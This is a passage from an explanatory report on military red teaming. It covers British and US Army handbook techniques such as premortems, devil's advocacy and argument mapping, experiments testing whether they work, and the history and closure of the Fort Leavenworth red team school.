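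It prefers a team formed for one particular plan over a standing team that reviews everything. The ideal size is six. A team of fewer than four lacks variety, and members contribute less when there are more than eight. The leader chooses the techniques, makes sure the team can get the information it needs, and must have enough standing that hostile planners cannot simply dismiss the results.

The ministry wants some members of a red team to be experts on the subject, who can examine the more technical aspects of the plan, and others to be intelligent, analytical people who do not know the subject and can see it afresh. This is the clearest support for lay reviewers in either handbook, but the ministry wants them to join experts and does not suggest that they could do the work alone. It also lists a perceived lack of expertise among the reasons that planners reject a red team's findings.

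### The Fort Leavenworth handbook

The Leavenworth school has revised its handbook many times since 2005. The seventh version also circulates as *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook 7.0* (2015) by TRADOC G2, the intelligence staff of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. A later edition, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook*, version 9.0, contains nearly fifty tools. Neither edition is official doctrine. The school says its approach is proven in units from brigades up to the Joint Staff, but it gives no measurements to support the claim.

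Four themes run through both editions:

- **Self-awareness.** Red teamers should understand their own beliefs and habits before they criticize other people's. Students keep a daily journal, study personality types and tell one another their life stories.
- **Cultural empathy.** Red teamers learn to ask better questions about how other societies see a situation, including what those societies think of the United States.
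- **Critical thinking.** This covers taking arguments apart, testing analogies and challenging assumptions.
- **Groupthink mitigation and decision support.** This covers ways of keeping a close-knit staff from agreeing too soon.

The first theme is more about the reviewer than the plan, so someone auditing a document can probably skip most of it. The techniques below come from the other three.

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for what happens when members of a cohesive group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies lists seven defects that Janis found in such groups' decisions. Some of them can show up in a written plan, where a lay reviewer can look for them. For example, the staff may have considered only two courses of action, never looked again at the risks of the one it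 chose, or made no contingency plans for foreseeable setbacks.

Most of the school's remedies let people give an opinion before they hear anyone else's. In "5 Will Get You 25", everyone writes on a card their answer to a question such as "What is the greatest obstacle to the plan?" They pass the cards around five times, and each time they score the card they hold from 1 to 5 without looking at the earlier scores. The group then hears the cards with the highest totals out of 25. The school recommends this for gathering opinions, not for making decisions. The caution is wise, since a logistics officer's warning could score badly because nobody else understood it.

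In one case the school reports in detail, the leaders of a laboratory at Fort Leavenworth spent two days with red team facilitators and seemed to have agreed on a plan for their most serious problem. A facilitator then asked for anonymous written votes and invited the director to predict the result. The director expected three abstentions and six votes in favour. Three people did abstain, but the other six all wrote that the plan could not work, mostly because nothing in it would force them to supply the data it required. The group spent the third day designing a plan that would. Anonymity was enough to bring out these objections without a premortem's imagined failure, though this is a single case that the school chose to report.

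The school places these tools within the Army's planning process. During the first two steps, when the staff receives the mission and analyses it, a red team can use "four ways of seeing" and stakeholder mapping to widen the staff's view of the problem. Brainstorming helps when the staff develops courses of action. The best time for a premortem is just before a wargame, whether that wargame tests the candidate courses of action or refines the chosen one. Anonymous scoring comes during the wargame and the final choice.

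The school wants red teams to join the planning early, so that the staff does not have to repeat steps, and to work mostly in the background. They should first raise a problem with the responsible staff officer. They should take it higher, eventually to the commander, only if the staff rejects a point that the red team leader considers critical. A civilian who sees the plan after it is written has missed most of these chances to raise problems, and the staff will have to redo more work to accept the objections.

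According to *Red Teaming*, a flyer from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies about the school, a red team consists mainly of officers but may include civilian government employees. These civilians would not be lay reviewers for long, because the school trains them and insists that red teamers understand the Army's planning process and have credibility in the area they are reviewing.

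*Maximize Your Returns*, an article published by the US Army War College, argues that trained red teams should work as dedicated planners throughout a major planning effort. This would give them a detailed knowledge of the plan's assumptions, but it would also give them a stake in the plan. The UK Ministry of Defence considers having no stake one of the main advantages of an outside team.

### Checking key assumptions

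The Leavenworth version of this technique has four steps. The reviewers write down the main judgement they are examining. They list everything that has to be true for it to hold, stated or not. They ask why each item must be true and whether it would remain true under all conditions. Finally, they keep only the items without which the judgement would fail, and consider what events or information would undermine them.

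The British assumptions review adds a search for phrases that can reveal unstated assumptions, such as "typically", "generally", "experience has shown" and "would have to be". For each assumption, the reviewers ask how confident they are in it and on what evidence, whether it might have been true in the past but not now, and how the plan would have to change if it were false. They then rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported. Caveated assumptions need monitoring or more research, and unsupported ones need a change to the plan.

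Suppose a brigade's plan depends on fuel arriving by sea and states that "experience has shown" the port can unload a tanker in 24 hours. A reviewer asks where the experience comes from. The staff says it comes from peacetime exercises, when civilian crews worked the pumps in shifts. In a war, some of those crews may have left the city. The reviewer rates the assumption as caveated and asks what the brigade will do if unloading takes three days.

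Nothing so far requires military knowledge, but to judge how serious a two-day delay would be, the reviewer has to know how much fuel the brigade carries and how quickly it uses it, or ask someone who does. The phrase search finds only assumptions that leave some trace in the wording. The four steps from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies include listing unstated assumptions, but they give no method for finding the ones the search misses.

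### Devil's advocacy

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where from 1587 an official was assigned to argue against each candidate for sainthood. In the British handbook, the devil's advocate argues that the plan will fail and explains why. The Ministry of Defence recommends choosing someone who was not closely involved in writing the plan, and rotating the role.

The technique is narrower at Leavenworth, where the advocate takes one belief and tries to prove its opposite, first with the evidence the staff already has, including any it set aside, and then with new evidence. The advocate then looks for faulty reasons, missing reasons and unstated assumptions in the case for the original belief. This version is harder but more useful, because the staff has to answer a rival explanation of its own evidence and cannot do so with general optimism.

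For example, a staff may believe that the enemy will give up a town because its artillery left last week. The advocate has to show that the enemy will defend it. The guns may have moved to a ridge behind the town, from which they can cover every approach. The trucks reported arriving at night, which the staff dismissed as routine supply, could have been carrying mines. The advocate looks for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations, such as fresh digging along the roads or orders for civilians to leave. Even if the staff still expects a withdrawal, it can now tell its scouts what to look for.

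The advocate in this example must know roughly how far guns can fire and what an army does when it prepares to defend a town. Without that knowledge, a lay reviewer can still state the opposite of any belief, but may support it with reasons no professional would take seriously. The ministry warns that an exercise nobody takes seriously can do harm by making people more confident in a plan that appears to have passed a test.

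### Four ways of seeing

This technique is for plans that depend on how other people will behave. The reviewers draw four boxes and write down how side X sees itself, how side Y sees itself, how X sees Y, and how Y sees X. They then compare each side's view of itself with the other side's view of it. The plan needs to deal with any large difference.

The UK Ministry of Defence uses the technique as one stage of stakeholder mapping. The reviewers list everyone who could affect the plan or be affected by it, perhaps 20 or 30 parties, and chart each one by its importance and support for the plan. They fill in the four boxes only for the most important supporters and opponents, and add what each side thinks about the issue.

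The handbook uses the ministry's account of the months before Pearl Harbor for other purposes, but the account fits the four boxes well. The United States stopped oil exports to Japan in 1941 and saw itself as applying pressure that would bring Japan to negotiate. Japan's military leaders thought the United States would accept the loss of a fleet and quickly settle. They thought their own country faced the loss of its empire, and they were willing to take great risks to prevent it. American officials knew that the Japanese doubted they could win a long war, and concluded that Japan would not start one. Each country's view of itself differed dangerously from the other's view of it.

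The boxes are easy to fill in with hindsight, but in 1941 an analyst would have needed to know Japanese politics well and to know what Japanese officers were saying to one another. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies says that the technique needs thorough research and that there are seldom only two parties. It mostly requires knowledge of a country and its leaders, so a diplomat or an area specialist who has never served may do this better than the planning staff. A reviewer who knows neither the country nor the military will guess, and will probably assume that the other side thinks the way the reviewer does.

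### Dissecting an argument

A plan contains an argument that the force should do something because certain things are true, even if the staff has not written it that way. In the British technique of argument mapping, reviewers start with a recommendation and work backwards. They write each conclusion, inference, stated fact and unproven assumption on a separate slip of paper, and arrange the slips to show which ones support which. They then mark the weak points in red, such as a fact that misrepresents its source, an inference that rests on an untested assumption, or a conclusion that does not follow from what comes before it. Slips that connect to nothing, which the Ministry of Defence calls "orphans", are either irrelevant or a sign that the staff left something unresolved. Finally, the reviewers trace each weak point forward to see which recommendations it affects.

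The Leavenworth equivalent, argument deconstruction, is a list of questions less about an argument's structure and more about its content. They include whether the author has defined the right problem, whether key words are vague, whether the statistics are misleading, what information is missing, and whether the same evidence supports another conclusion.

A plan might recommend that a brigade cross a river by the northern bridge because the crossing takes four hours and the enemy's reserves are six hours away. The brigade would therefore be across before they arrive. A reviewer traces the four hours to a calculation in an annex and finds that it assumes daylight, but the timetable has the crossing begin at two in the morning. The calculation also leaves out an engineer battalion listed in another annex. One remaining sentence, about the southern road flooding in spring, supports nothing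 else in the plan. The staff may have rejected a southern crossing for that reason and deleted the discussion, so the reviewer asks them whether they did.

A careful reader with no military background could find all three of these problems, because they are contradictions and gaps within the document. Argument mapping therefore depends less on operational expertise than the other techniques here. But if the plan said four hours everywhere and the true figure was nine, the map would look sound. Someone who has moved a brigade across a bridge at night would notice the error, while a lay reviewer would have to know that the figure needed checking and whom to ask.

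### What-if analysis and alternative futures

The handbooks use "what-if analysis" for more than one procedure. The UK Ministry of Defence says that in the traditional form people imagine that a plan has failed and work backwards, which is nearly a premortem. Its own quick version works forwards. The reviewer writes the problem in the middle of a page, lists possible losses on one side and possible gains on the other, and adds branches for the risks of each. Listing both is meant to counter a known effect of wording, since people tend to take more risks when thinking about losses and fewer when thinking about gains.

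Alternative futures analysis is slower and suits situations where nobody can confidently predict what will happen. The reviewers list the factors that could shape events and choose the two that are most important and most uncertain. They turn each factor into a scale between two extremes, then cross the scales to make four possible futures. They describe each future and how it came about. They can then ask how the plan would do in each one, and choose signposts that would show which is approaching. According to the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, this can take several hours or several days, and a large exercise may need outside experts and trained facilitators.

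For the evacuation, the two factors might be whether the host government cooperates and whether the port stays open. The staff wrote its plan for a cooperative government and an open port. If the government cooperates but the port closes, everyone has to leave by air, and the reviewer can ask whether there are enough aircraft. If the port is open but the government is hostile, the private shipping companies may refuse to come. If the government is hostile and the port is closed, the force may have to seize an airfield, which the plan doesn't cover. A reviewer using RAND's method could easily miss this last case, because the method normally takes failures one at a time.

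The difficulty is in choosing two factors that matter to the plan and can vary independently. If a hostile government would certainly close the port, one of the four futures cannot happen, and the reviewers should choose a different second factor. A political analyst may be well equipped to judge this. Working out what the force could do in each future takes operational expertise, but a reviewer without it can still show the staff that the plan covers only one of the four futures.

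## Controlled experiments on the techniques

The handbooks explain how to run a premortem or appoint a devil's advocate, but they contain almost no measurements of whether a plan gets better as a result. Psychologists and engineers have run experiments to find out. They measured four different outcomes, which people who recommend the techniques often confuse:

- reviewers raise more objections;
- reviewers raise better objections;
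- people become less confident in the plan;
- the plan works better when someone carries it out.

Achieving one outcome on this list does not guarantee another. A staff can write down thirty objections and miss the one that matters, or lose confidence in a sound plan. Commanders presumably care most about the last outcome on the list, which experimenters have measured least often.

### The 30 percent figure

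Klein's 2007 article supports the premortem with one paper, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. Klein's article, however, reports a 30 percent gain in people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". To measure that, the experimenters would have needed to know the events' true causes and check each reason against them. Mitchell and colleagues were more careful, writing that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making", as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy.

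Klein's version has spread. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats it, including the word "correctly", in advice to people who build machine-learning systems. A management textbook from the City University of New York also presents the result as a 30 percent gain in the ability to identify reasons.

The finding is modest. A reviewer who would have listed ten reasons for a plan's failure might list thirteen. The extra three could include a fuel shortage that would stop the operation, or they could just restate some of the first ten.

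Even the premortem's gain in quantity depends on what it is compared with. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with an exercise in which people imagine the worst case. In one experiment, 72 people reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. In another, 82 people reviewed a complex plan that was new to them, and those doing a premortem gave more reasons. The second result is more relevant to a lay reviewer, who also starts with an unfamiliar plan. In both experiments the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a reviewer with enough time might learn something by trying both.

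### Lower confidence

Several of the later trials measured confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza epidemic. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either list. The students then proposed solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

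A fall in confidence is good only if people were too confident to begin with. Suppose a plan has a 60 percent chance of success. One staff puts the chance at 85 percent and another at 50, and a premortem lowers both estimates by 15 points. The first staff's estimate is now 10 points too high instead of 25, but the second's is 25 points too low instead of 10, and that staff may abandon a plan it should have carried out. Since nobody knew the lockdown plan's real chance of success, the experiment could not show whether the premortem made the students' estimates more accurate. The recovery in confidence is just as hard to interpret, because the students may have repaired the plan or may simply have felt better after writing something down.

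*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes a smaller experiment with a more ordinary plan. The researchers asked 53 students to imagine that their university had suffered a possible security breach and had given everyone five days to change their email password. Some imagined that this plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. The students who imagined failure lost more confidence than either of the other groups (*p* = .024), and only they differed from the unrelated-task group. This suggests that thinking about the future in detail lowers confidence only when people imagine failure.

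Keysor and colleagues then compared 43 other students doing premortems alone or in groups. They had expected the groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for a civilian who has to work alone, but the experiment was small enough to miss a moderate difference and measured only confidence and self-rated understanding of the plan.

Gandhi (2021) ran the largest trials with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. *Problems with Premortems* reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Premortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. However, people who did a premortem were also more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their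 control, such as luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research or revising a prediction.

These participants were judging their own prospects, as a planning staff does when it runs a premortem on its own draft. Such a staff could easily list only storms, unreliable allies and a lucky enemy as causes of failure, and then change nothing. The British version of the premortem offers some protection because reviewers have to trace each failure to a decision in the plan. Outside reviewers may be less prone to this error because their reputations don't depend on the plan, but Gandhi's studies did not include outsiders.

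### Better objections

The best evidence on the quality of objections comes from an experiment that Gallop and Bischoff published in 2016. Their 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers. According to Collins, Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned them to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team then received the same scenario, a project to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan.

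A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique each team had used, rated each risk for creativity and plausibility and each change for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as good only if it scored above 70 on both scales. The premortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed better changes. The scenario came from a real project, and the panel found that the premortem teams were also better at anticipating the serious and unexpected problems that had occurred in it.

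That last measure counts correctly identified causes, which the 30 percent figure only appears to do. It still comes from one scenario. Each team produced a joint list, so the 101 participants amount to between 17 and 25 independent results. Gallop reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation on the same comparison, that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests. The participants knew how such projects work, so the experiment supports giving a team of engineers a premortem rather than a brainstorming session, but it does not show what a team of lawyers or diplomats would have found.

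In an earlier trial, reported in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (1996), Cohen, Freeman and colleagues gave serving Army officers a military problem to test the crystal ball technique, which is related to the premortem. The officer picks a judgement, however certain it seems, and imagines that an infallible source has declared it wrong. The officer explains how it could be wrong, is told that this explanation is incorrect, and has to give another, until the list of explanations is thorough.

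In one class, a battalion officer was certain that an enemy would cross a river at a point that was close, shallow and well concealed. The technique produced nine ways this could be wrong. For example, the enemy might expect resistance there, might lack river-crossing equipment, might have equipment good enough to cross anywhere, might fly over, or might not need to cross at all. The class then decided whether to dismiss each possibility, ask for intelligence, change the plan, prepare a reserve, or accept the risk. In RAND's terms, the nine possibilities are ways a load-bearing assumption could fail, and several of the responses are shaping or hedging actions.

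For the experiment, 29 officers at Fort Lewis received 90 minutes of training, which covered the crystal ball and a method for dealing with conflicting evidence. Eight officers at Fort Riley served as controls. All of them read about the invasion of a fictional island, before and after the training period, and judged a series of assessments about it. The results after training were as follows:

| Measure | Trained officers | Controls | Significant? |
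|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments per problem part | 2.3 | 1.6 | No (*p* = .133) |
| Quality of arguments, rated 1 to 5 by military experts | 3.13 | 2.75 | No (*p* = .061) |
| Share of statements that were neutral, neither for nor against the assessment | 25% | 39% | Yes (*p* = .010 for relevant against neutral statements) |
| Accuracy, problem 12 (maximum 5) | 3.7 | 2.1 | Yes (*p* = .039) |
| Accuracy, problem 14 (maximum 5) | 4.3 | 3.6 | Yes (*p* = .026) |

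"Accuracy" here means agreement with one retired lieutenant general. A second expert often disagreed with him, by an average of more than one point on the five-point scale. Cohen and colleagues tested accuracy on eight problems and found a significant gain on only these two. If the training had no effect and the eight tests were independent, two or more such results would occur about 6 percent of the time. The controls came from another base and had more experience on average (about 13 years against 10). With only eight controls, a large real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The report's abstract nevertheless states that trained officers generated "more accurate arguments".

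Before the analysis, the general had picked Problem 14, which concerned the island's politics, as the problem most likely to show a benefit from questioning assumptions. The officers read that the elected governor was popular and the standard of living was rising, followed by the assessment that the population would generally support an American invasion force. They then learned that a nationalist party had been drawing large crowds and that nobody had reported any civilian resistance to the first invader. One officer objected that people might back their governor without supporting foreign troops. A civilian could have made that objection, so the best predicted result in the trial came from a question that required little knowledge of tactics, although only officers answered it.

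Unlike the students in the premortem trials, the trained officers did not lose confidence overall. The officers who produced the most arguments before the training also increased their number of arguments the most. Cohen and colleagues believe that these skills need "a relatively strong base of familiarity" with the subject. The pattern fits that view but does not prove it, since the officers who produce the most arguments are not necessarily the most knowledgeable.

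### Results in execution

To see whether a technique improves results, experimenters need plans that someone will carry out soon afterwards. *Premortem light* (2016) describes a trial with 48 Reserve Officers' Training Corps cadets at Michigan Technological University, who attempted six unfamiliar challenges on a field course in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for three of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other three, so the researchers could compare the same team's results under both methods.

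With the premortem, the teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, and were less likely to fixate on one approach. They took no longer to complete the course overall. In a fuller analysis the following year, which put the number of cadets at 52, the teams again committed fewer fouls and fixated less, with no change in planning or execution time.

This is the most direct evidence that a premortem can improve what happens after planning. The cadets were also closer to a military staff than students reading about passwords. However, they planned only minutes ahead, could see the obstacle, and carried out the plan themselves, so a cadet who realized that a plank was too short could fetch another. Someone auditing a theatre-level plan has to persuade others to change it, months before anyone learns whether the change was right. The cadets also knew when they were using the new method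 and may have tried harder.

A related trial suggests that some of the benefit may come from talking before starting. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, asked 119 teams of three to solve as many puzzles as they could in a fixed time. Some teams first held an "event preview", in which they discussed what they expected, what result they wanted, what would help, what would hinder, and what they would do. These teams performed and communicated better than teams that held no preview. A preview focuses mainly on success and doesn't require anyone to imagine failure, and the trial had no premortem group. If a premortem beats doing nothing, the advantage might therefore come from discussion that any sensible meeting would provide.

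The next table shows the main results of the premortem and crystal ball trials for each of the four outcomes. An empty cell means the outcome is not among that trial's main results.

| Trial | More objections | Better objections | Lower confidence | Better results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, Russo and Pennington | About 30% more | | | |
| Michigan Tech, against imagining the worst case | In one experiment of two | | | |
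| Veinott and colleagues | | | Yes | |
| Keysor and colleagues | | | Yes | |
| Gandhi | | | Yes | No more steps to improve results |
| Gallop and Bischoff | | Yes | | |
| Cohen and colleagues | No significant gain | More relevant; quality gain not significant | No | |
| *Premortem light* | | | | Fewer errors, same time |

### Devil's advocacy and sincere dissent

Research on devil's advocacy has mostly compared it with other kinds of disagreement, such as dialectical inquiry, in which part of the group builds a second plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. A devil's advocate only criticizes the existing plan, much like an auditor.

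In a 1986 laboratory study, *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than groups that sought consensus. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together.

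Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, got the opposite result on assumptions. They gave 25 groups a complex planning task with no clear solution. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to write their plans. Since the two experiments disagree, they are not good evidence that a reviewer must write a rival plan to find faulty assumptions. Both measured the quality of what groups wrote, and neither had anyone carry out a plan.

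The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has asked whether an assigned critic works as well as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and exchanged arguments with other people, whose contributions the experimenters had written beforehand. Two of them agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third also agreed in some groups, but argued for a high award in others. The participant believed either that this was the dissenter's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked for someone to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical either way, so any difference in the participant's thinking had to come from what the participant believed about the dissenter.

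Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers coded these thoughts. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view, since the role had given them something to argue against without making them doubt that view.

Participants in this experiment did not know the devil's advocate's real opinion, which might have explained the result. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore added groups that did know. The advocate's real opinion matched the assigned position in some of these groups but not in others. The researchers also counted and rated the solutions participants proposed, instead of relying only on participants' thoughts. Sincere dissent did better than all three forms of devil's advocacy.

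Surprisingly, sincere dissent beat even an advocate known to agree with the assigned position. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who truly holds another view stimulates other people's thinking, but nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. The group also knows that a role player has no reason to change position in response to a good answer.

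The lesson for a headquarters is to look for someone who already doubts the plan before assigning anyone to play devil's advocate. Rotating the role, as the UK Ministry of Defence advises, spreads the unpleasant work fairly but makes it more likely that the advocate believes in the plan. A lay reviewer should likewise present only the objections that he or she actually holds, and raise the rest as questions. Nemeth adds that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if that person is wrong. A civilian's mistaken objection might therefore help a silent logistics officer to speak up. The experiments suggest this is possible, but they used compensation cases and similar problems, with no military hierarchy.

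### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies use many of the methods in the two handbooks under the name "structured analytic techniques". These methods include the key assumptions check, devil's advocacy, what-if analysis and the analysis of competing hypotheses. Agencies adopted them widely before anyone had tested most of them.

In a 2016 RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the American agencies had made little systematic effort to measure whether the techniques worked. In their pilot comparison of intelligence publications, those that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications than the others. This corresponds roughly to the first of the four outcomes, more objections. The comparison does not show whether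 the wider range included what later happened. Analysts had also chosen when to use the techniques, and may have used them for the questions that already had the most possible answers.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock went further in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), arguing that the techniques have two design flaws. First, each technique pushes judgement in one direction, although people can err in either. A method for reducing overconfidence will make an underconfident analyst worse, as in the example of the two staffs. Second, the techniques are meant to reduce bias, meaning errors that lean the same way, but may increase noise, meaning random variation between analysts or between one analyst's judgements on different days. Dividing a problem into many small ratings gives people more chances to be inconsistent, and the neat table at the end doesn't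 show this inconsistency.

The analysis of competing hypotheses is a good test of their argument because it consists of such ratings. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. A staff could use the method to judge which of three roads an enemy will take.

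Experimenters have tested this method more than most of the others. In 2008 Lehner, Adelman, Cheikes and Brown found that it made participants less likely to favour evidence for their existing view, but only if they had no experience of intelligence analysis. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not, using a task whose correct answer could be calculated. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent than those of the untrained group.

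Dhami, Belton and Mandel studied how 50 analysts worked through such a task in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019). Analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. Mandel and colleagues improved accuracy much more by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent.

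A different kind of training has had clearer effects. *Debiasing Decisions* reports two experiments in which a single session with a computer game or an instructional video produced medium to large reductions in biases that matter in intelligence work, including confirmation bias and anchoring (staying too close to the first number one hears). The researchers measured only the biases, and people who improved on those tests may not be better at finding flaws in a military plan, such as a bridge that is too weak for tanks.

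The results for analysis of competing hypotheses are evidence against using one elaborate technique for one kind of task, judging which explanation is true. Auditors of a plan mostly have a different task, finding what the plan left out. For that task, the analysts' improvement in judging the usefulness of information may matter more than their slight loss of accuracy. But the warning about noise is relevant to any audit that ends by scoring twenty assumptions and adding up the scores.

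### What a laboratory leaves out

People who use premortems can reasonably reply to weak or mixed results that, in most experiments, strangers review a plan none of them wrote, with no superior present and nothing at stake. If a premortem works mainly by getting a silent colleague to speak, as in Klein's example of the slow algorithm, most of its value won't show up in an experiment where nobody is withholding a concern.

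McDermott (2023) describes a small demonstration of this in a class Klein taught in 2022. Klein let the participants study the agenda and then asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events and had explained them away. McDermott also recalls that an earlier premortem with Klein got everyone talking, and that there was pressure to say something insightful to seem to belong in the room. That pressure can lead people to raise concerns they would otherwise not mention, but it can also make them invent objections to impress their colleagues.

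Defenders add that many organizations run premortems badly. Klein and two co-authors make this complaint about investment firms in *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, a paper discussed in Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*. Defenders also cite experience. For example, former red team members say in testimony published by the Atlantic Council that they learned something from every premortem in about two dozen reviews of US defence concepts, and EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, reviewed 39 premortems at a US nuclear site. These records have no comparison groups, so they cannot show what an ordinary meeting would have uncovered.

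The reply is strongest for a premortem held by the people who wrote a plan or will carry it out. It gives less support to a civilian reading the document alone, who relies on the mental exercise that the laboratory does test. Psychologists also know how to test the social effect directly, and the reply would not apply to unfavourable results from such a test. In a "hidden profile" experiment, each member of a group receives different information, and the group can reach the right answer only if members share what they alone know. Stasser and Titus ran an experiment of this kind in 1985 and found that groups whose members began with different preferences did no better than groups whose members agreed. None of the premortem trials described here used this design. A researcher could give one junior officer the true unloading time at a port, put a confident colonel in charge of the meeting, and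 count how often the group learns the true time with and without a premortem.

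## What became of the red team schools and offices

The US Army ran a red teaming school at Fort Leavenworth and placed its graduates in headquarters, and the UK Ministry of Defence set up an office to challenge its own thinking. These institutions used red teaming on real plans for years, so they could have supplied evidence that laboratory experiments can't. Officials in both countries described in some detail how they organized this work, but wrote much less about whether it improved any plans.

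### The school at Fort Leavenworth

The Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) in response to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The American military magazine *Coffee or Die* reports that a Pentagon team had found groupthink and rigid preconceptions among military leaders, which made them slow to adapt to insurgents with simple weapons. A UFMCS flyer traces the school to recommendations by an intelligence task force that reported to the Army's Chief of Staff. The U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gave the school's mandate as helping students "escape the influence of Western military thought". Students therefore spent much of their time studying other cultures as well as the techniques in the school's handbook.

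Published accounts put the start of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the Army's red team school, in 2004, 2005 or 2006. The Army established the school in 2005 and teaching began in 2006, according to a booklet about it that the Army's Training and Doctrine Command issued in about 2008. Writers who give 2006 are probably counting from the first classes, and those who give 2004 from the studies that led to the school.

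In 2012 the school offered four courses, which UFMCS (2012) described as follows:

| Course | Length | Frequency | Who could attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team leader | 18 weeks | Twice a year | Majors to colonels. By exception, captains, senior warrant officers, staff sergeants and above, civil servants from grade GS-09, and contractors |
| Red team leader, "stop-gap" version | 9 weeks | Every quarter | Majors to colonels, and others by exception. Units about to deploy had priority |
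| Red team member | 6 weeks | Every quarter | Captains and above, senior warrant officers, staff sergeants and above, civil servants from grade GS-09, and contractors |
| Critical thinking for practitioners | 2 weeks | Twice a year | Anyone, especially soldiers from units without a red team |

Civil servants could take the six-week course on the same terms as officers but needed an exception to take the leader's course. The school evidently believed that civilians could learn the techniques, but the entry requirements do not show whether civilian graduates found the same faults in plans as officers did.

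UFMCS's *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009) counts 228 graduates between 2006 and July 2009. The Army wanted many of them to work in small permanent teams. A division would have three red team officers under a lieutenant colonel, and a corps, the next level up, would have five under a colonel. The leader would hold about the same rank as the senior staff officers whose work the team criticized. The other members would mostly be majors who had specialized in foreign areas, strategy or intelligence.

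The teams reported to the commander or the chief of staff. They belonged to the headquarters but did not have to produce its routine documents, which gave them time and some distance from the plan. In the booklet, Training and Doctrine Command acknowledged that it was "difficult to quantify the value" of such a small team and relied on comments from graduates and commanders instead. A former chief of staff of the corps headquarters in Iraq said that red teams made sure planners always considered political, social, economic and cultural factors.

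Comments like this show that some senior officers liked having a red team, but the Army chose them for a booklet promoting the programme. It could have learned more by introducing the teams in stages and comparing plans from headquarters that had a team with plans from those still waiting for one. Even a simple log of each objection, whether the staff accepted it, and what happened later would have been better evidence than testimonials.

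### The closure

By October 2020 the Army had decided to stop funding the school and spend its $2.5 million budget on other priorities. Lex Oren Jr., an Army Reserve officer, writes in *Maximize Your Returns* that the funding ended in October 2021, but Oren's source is a Forbes article last updated on 26 October 2020, with a headline about the Army moving to close the school. Funding may have continued until October 2021, when a new American fiscal year began, or Oren may have the year wrong.

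The Army was preparing for a possible war with Russia or China when it closed the school. At about the same time, it closed two other organizations that had helped it learn from combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. Coffee or Die Magazine quotes Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer and Pentagon official, who called the school's closure shortsighted. Bucci agreed that the Army had to prepare for a major war but thought a small one was still far more likely. He compared the closure to the Army's decision after Vietnam that it would never fight another counterinsurgency. Bryce Hoffman, the first civilian to graduate from the leader's course, called the school the "gold standard" for red team training and said every organization needed red teaming more than ever.

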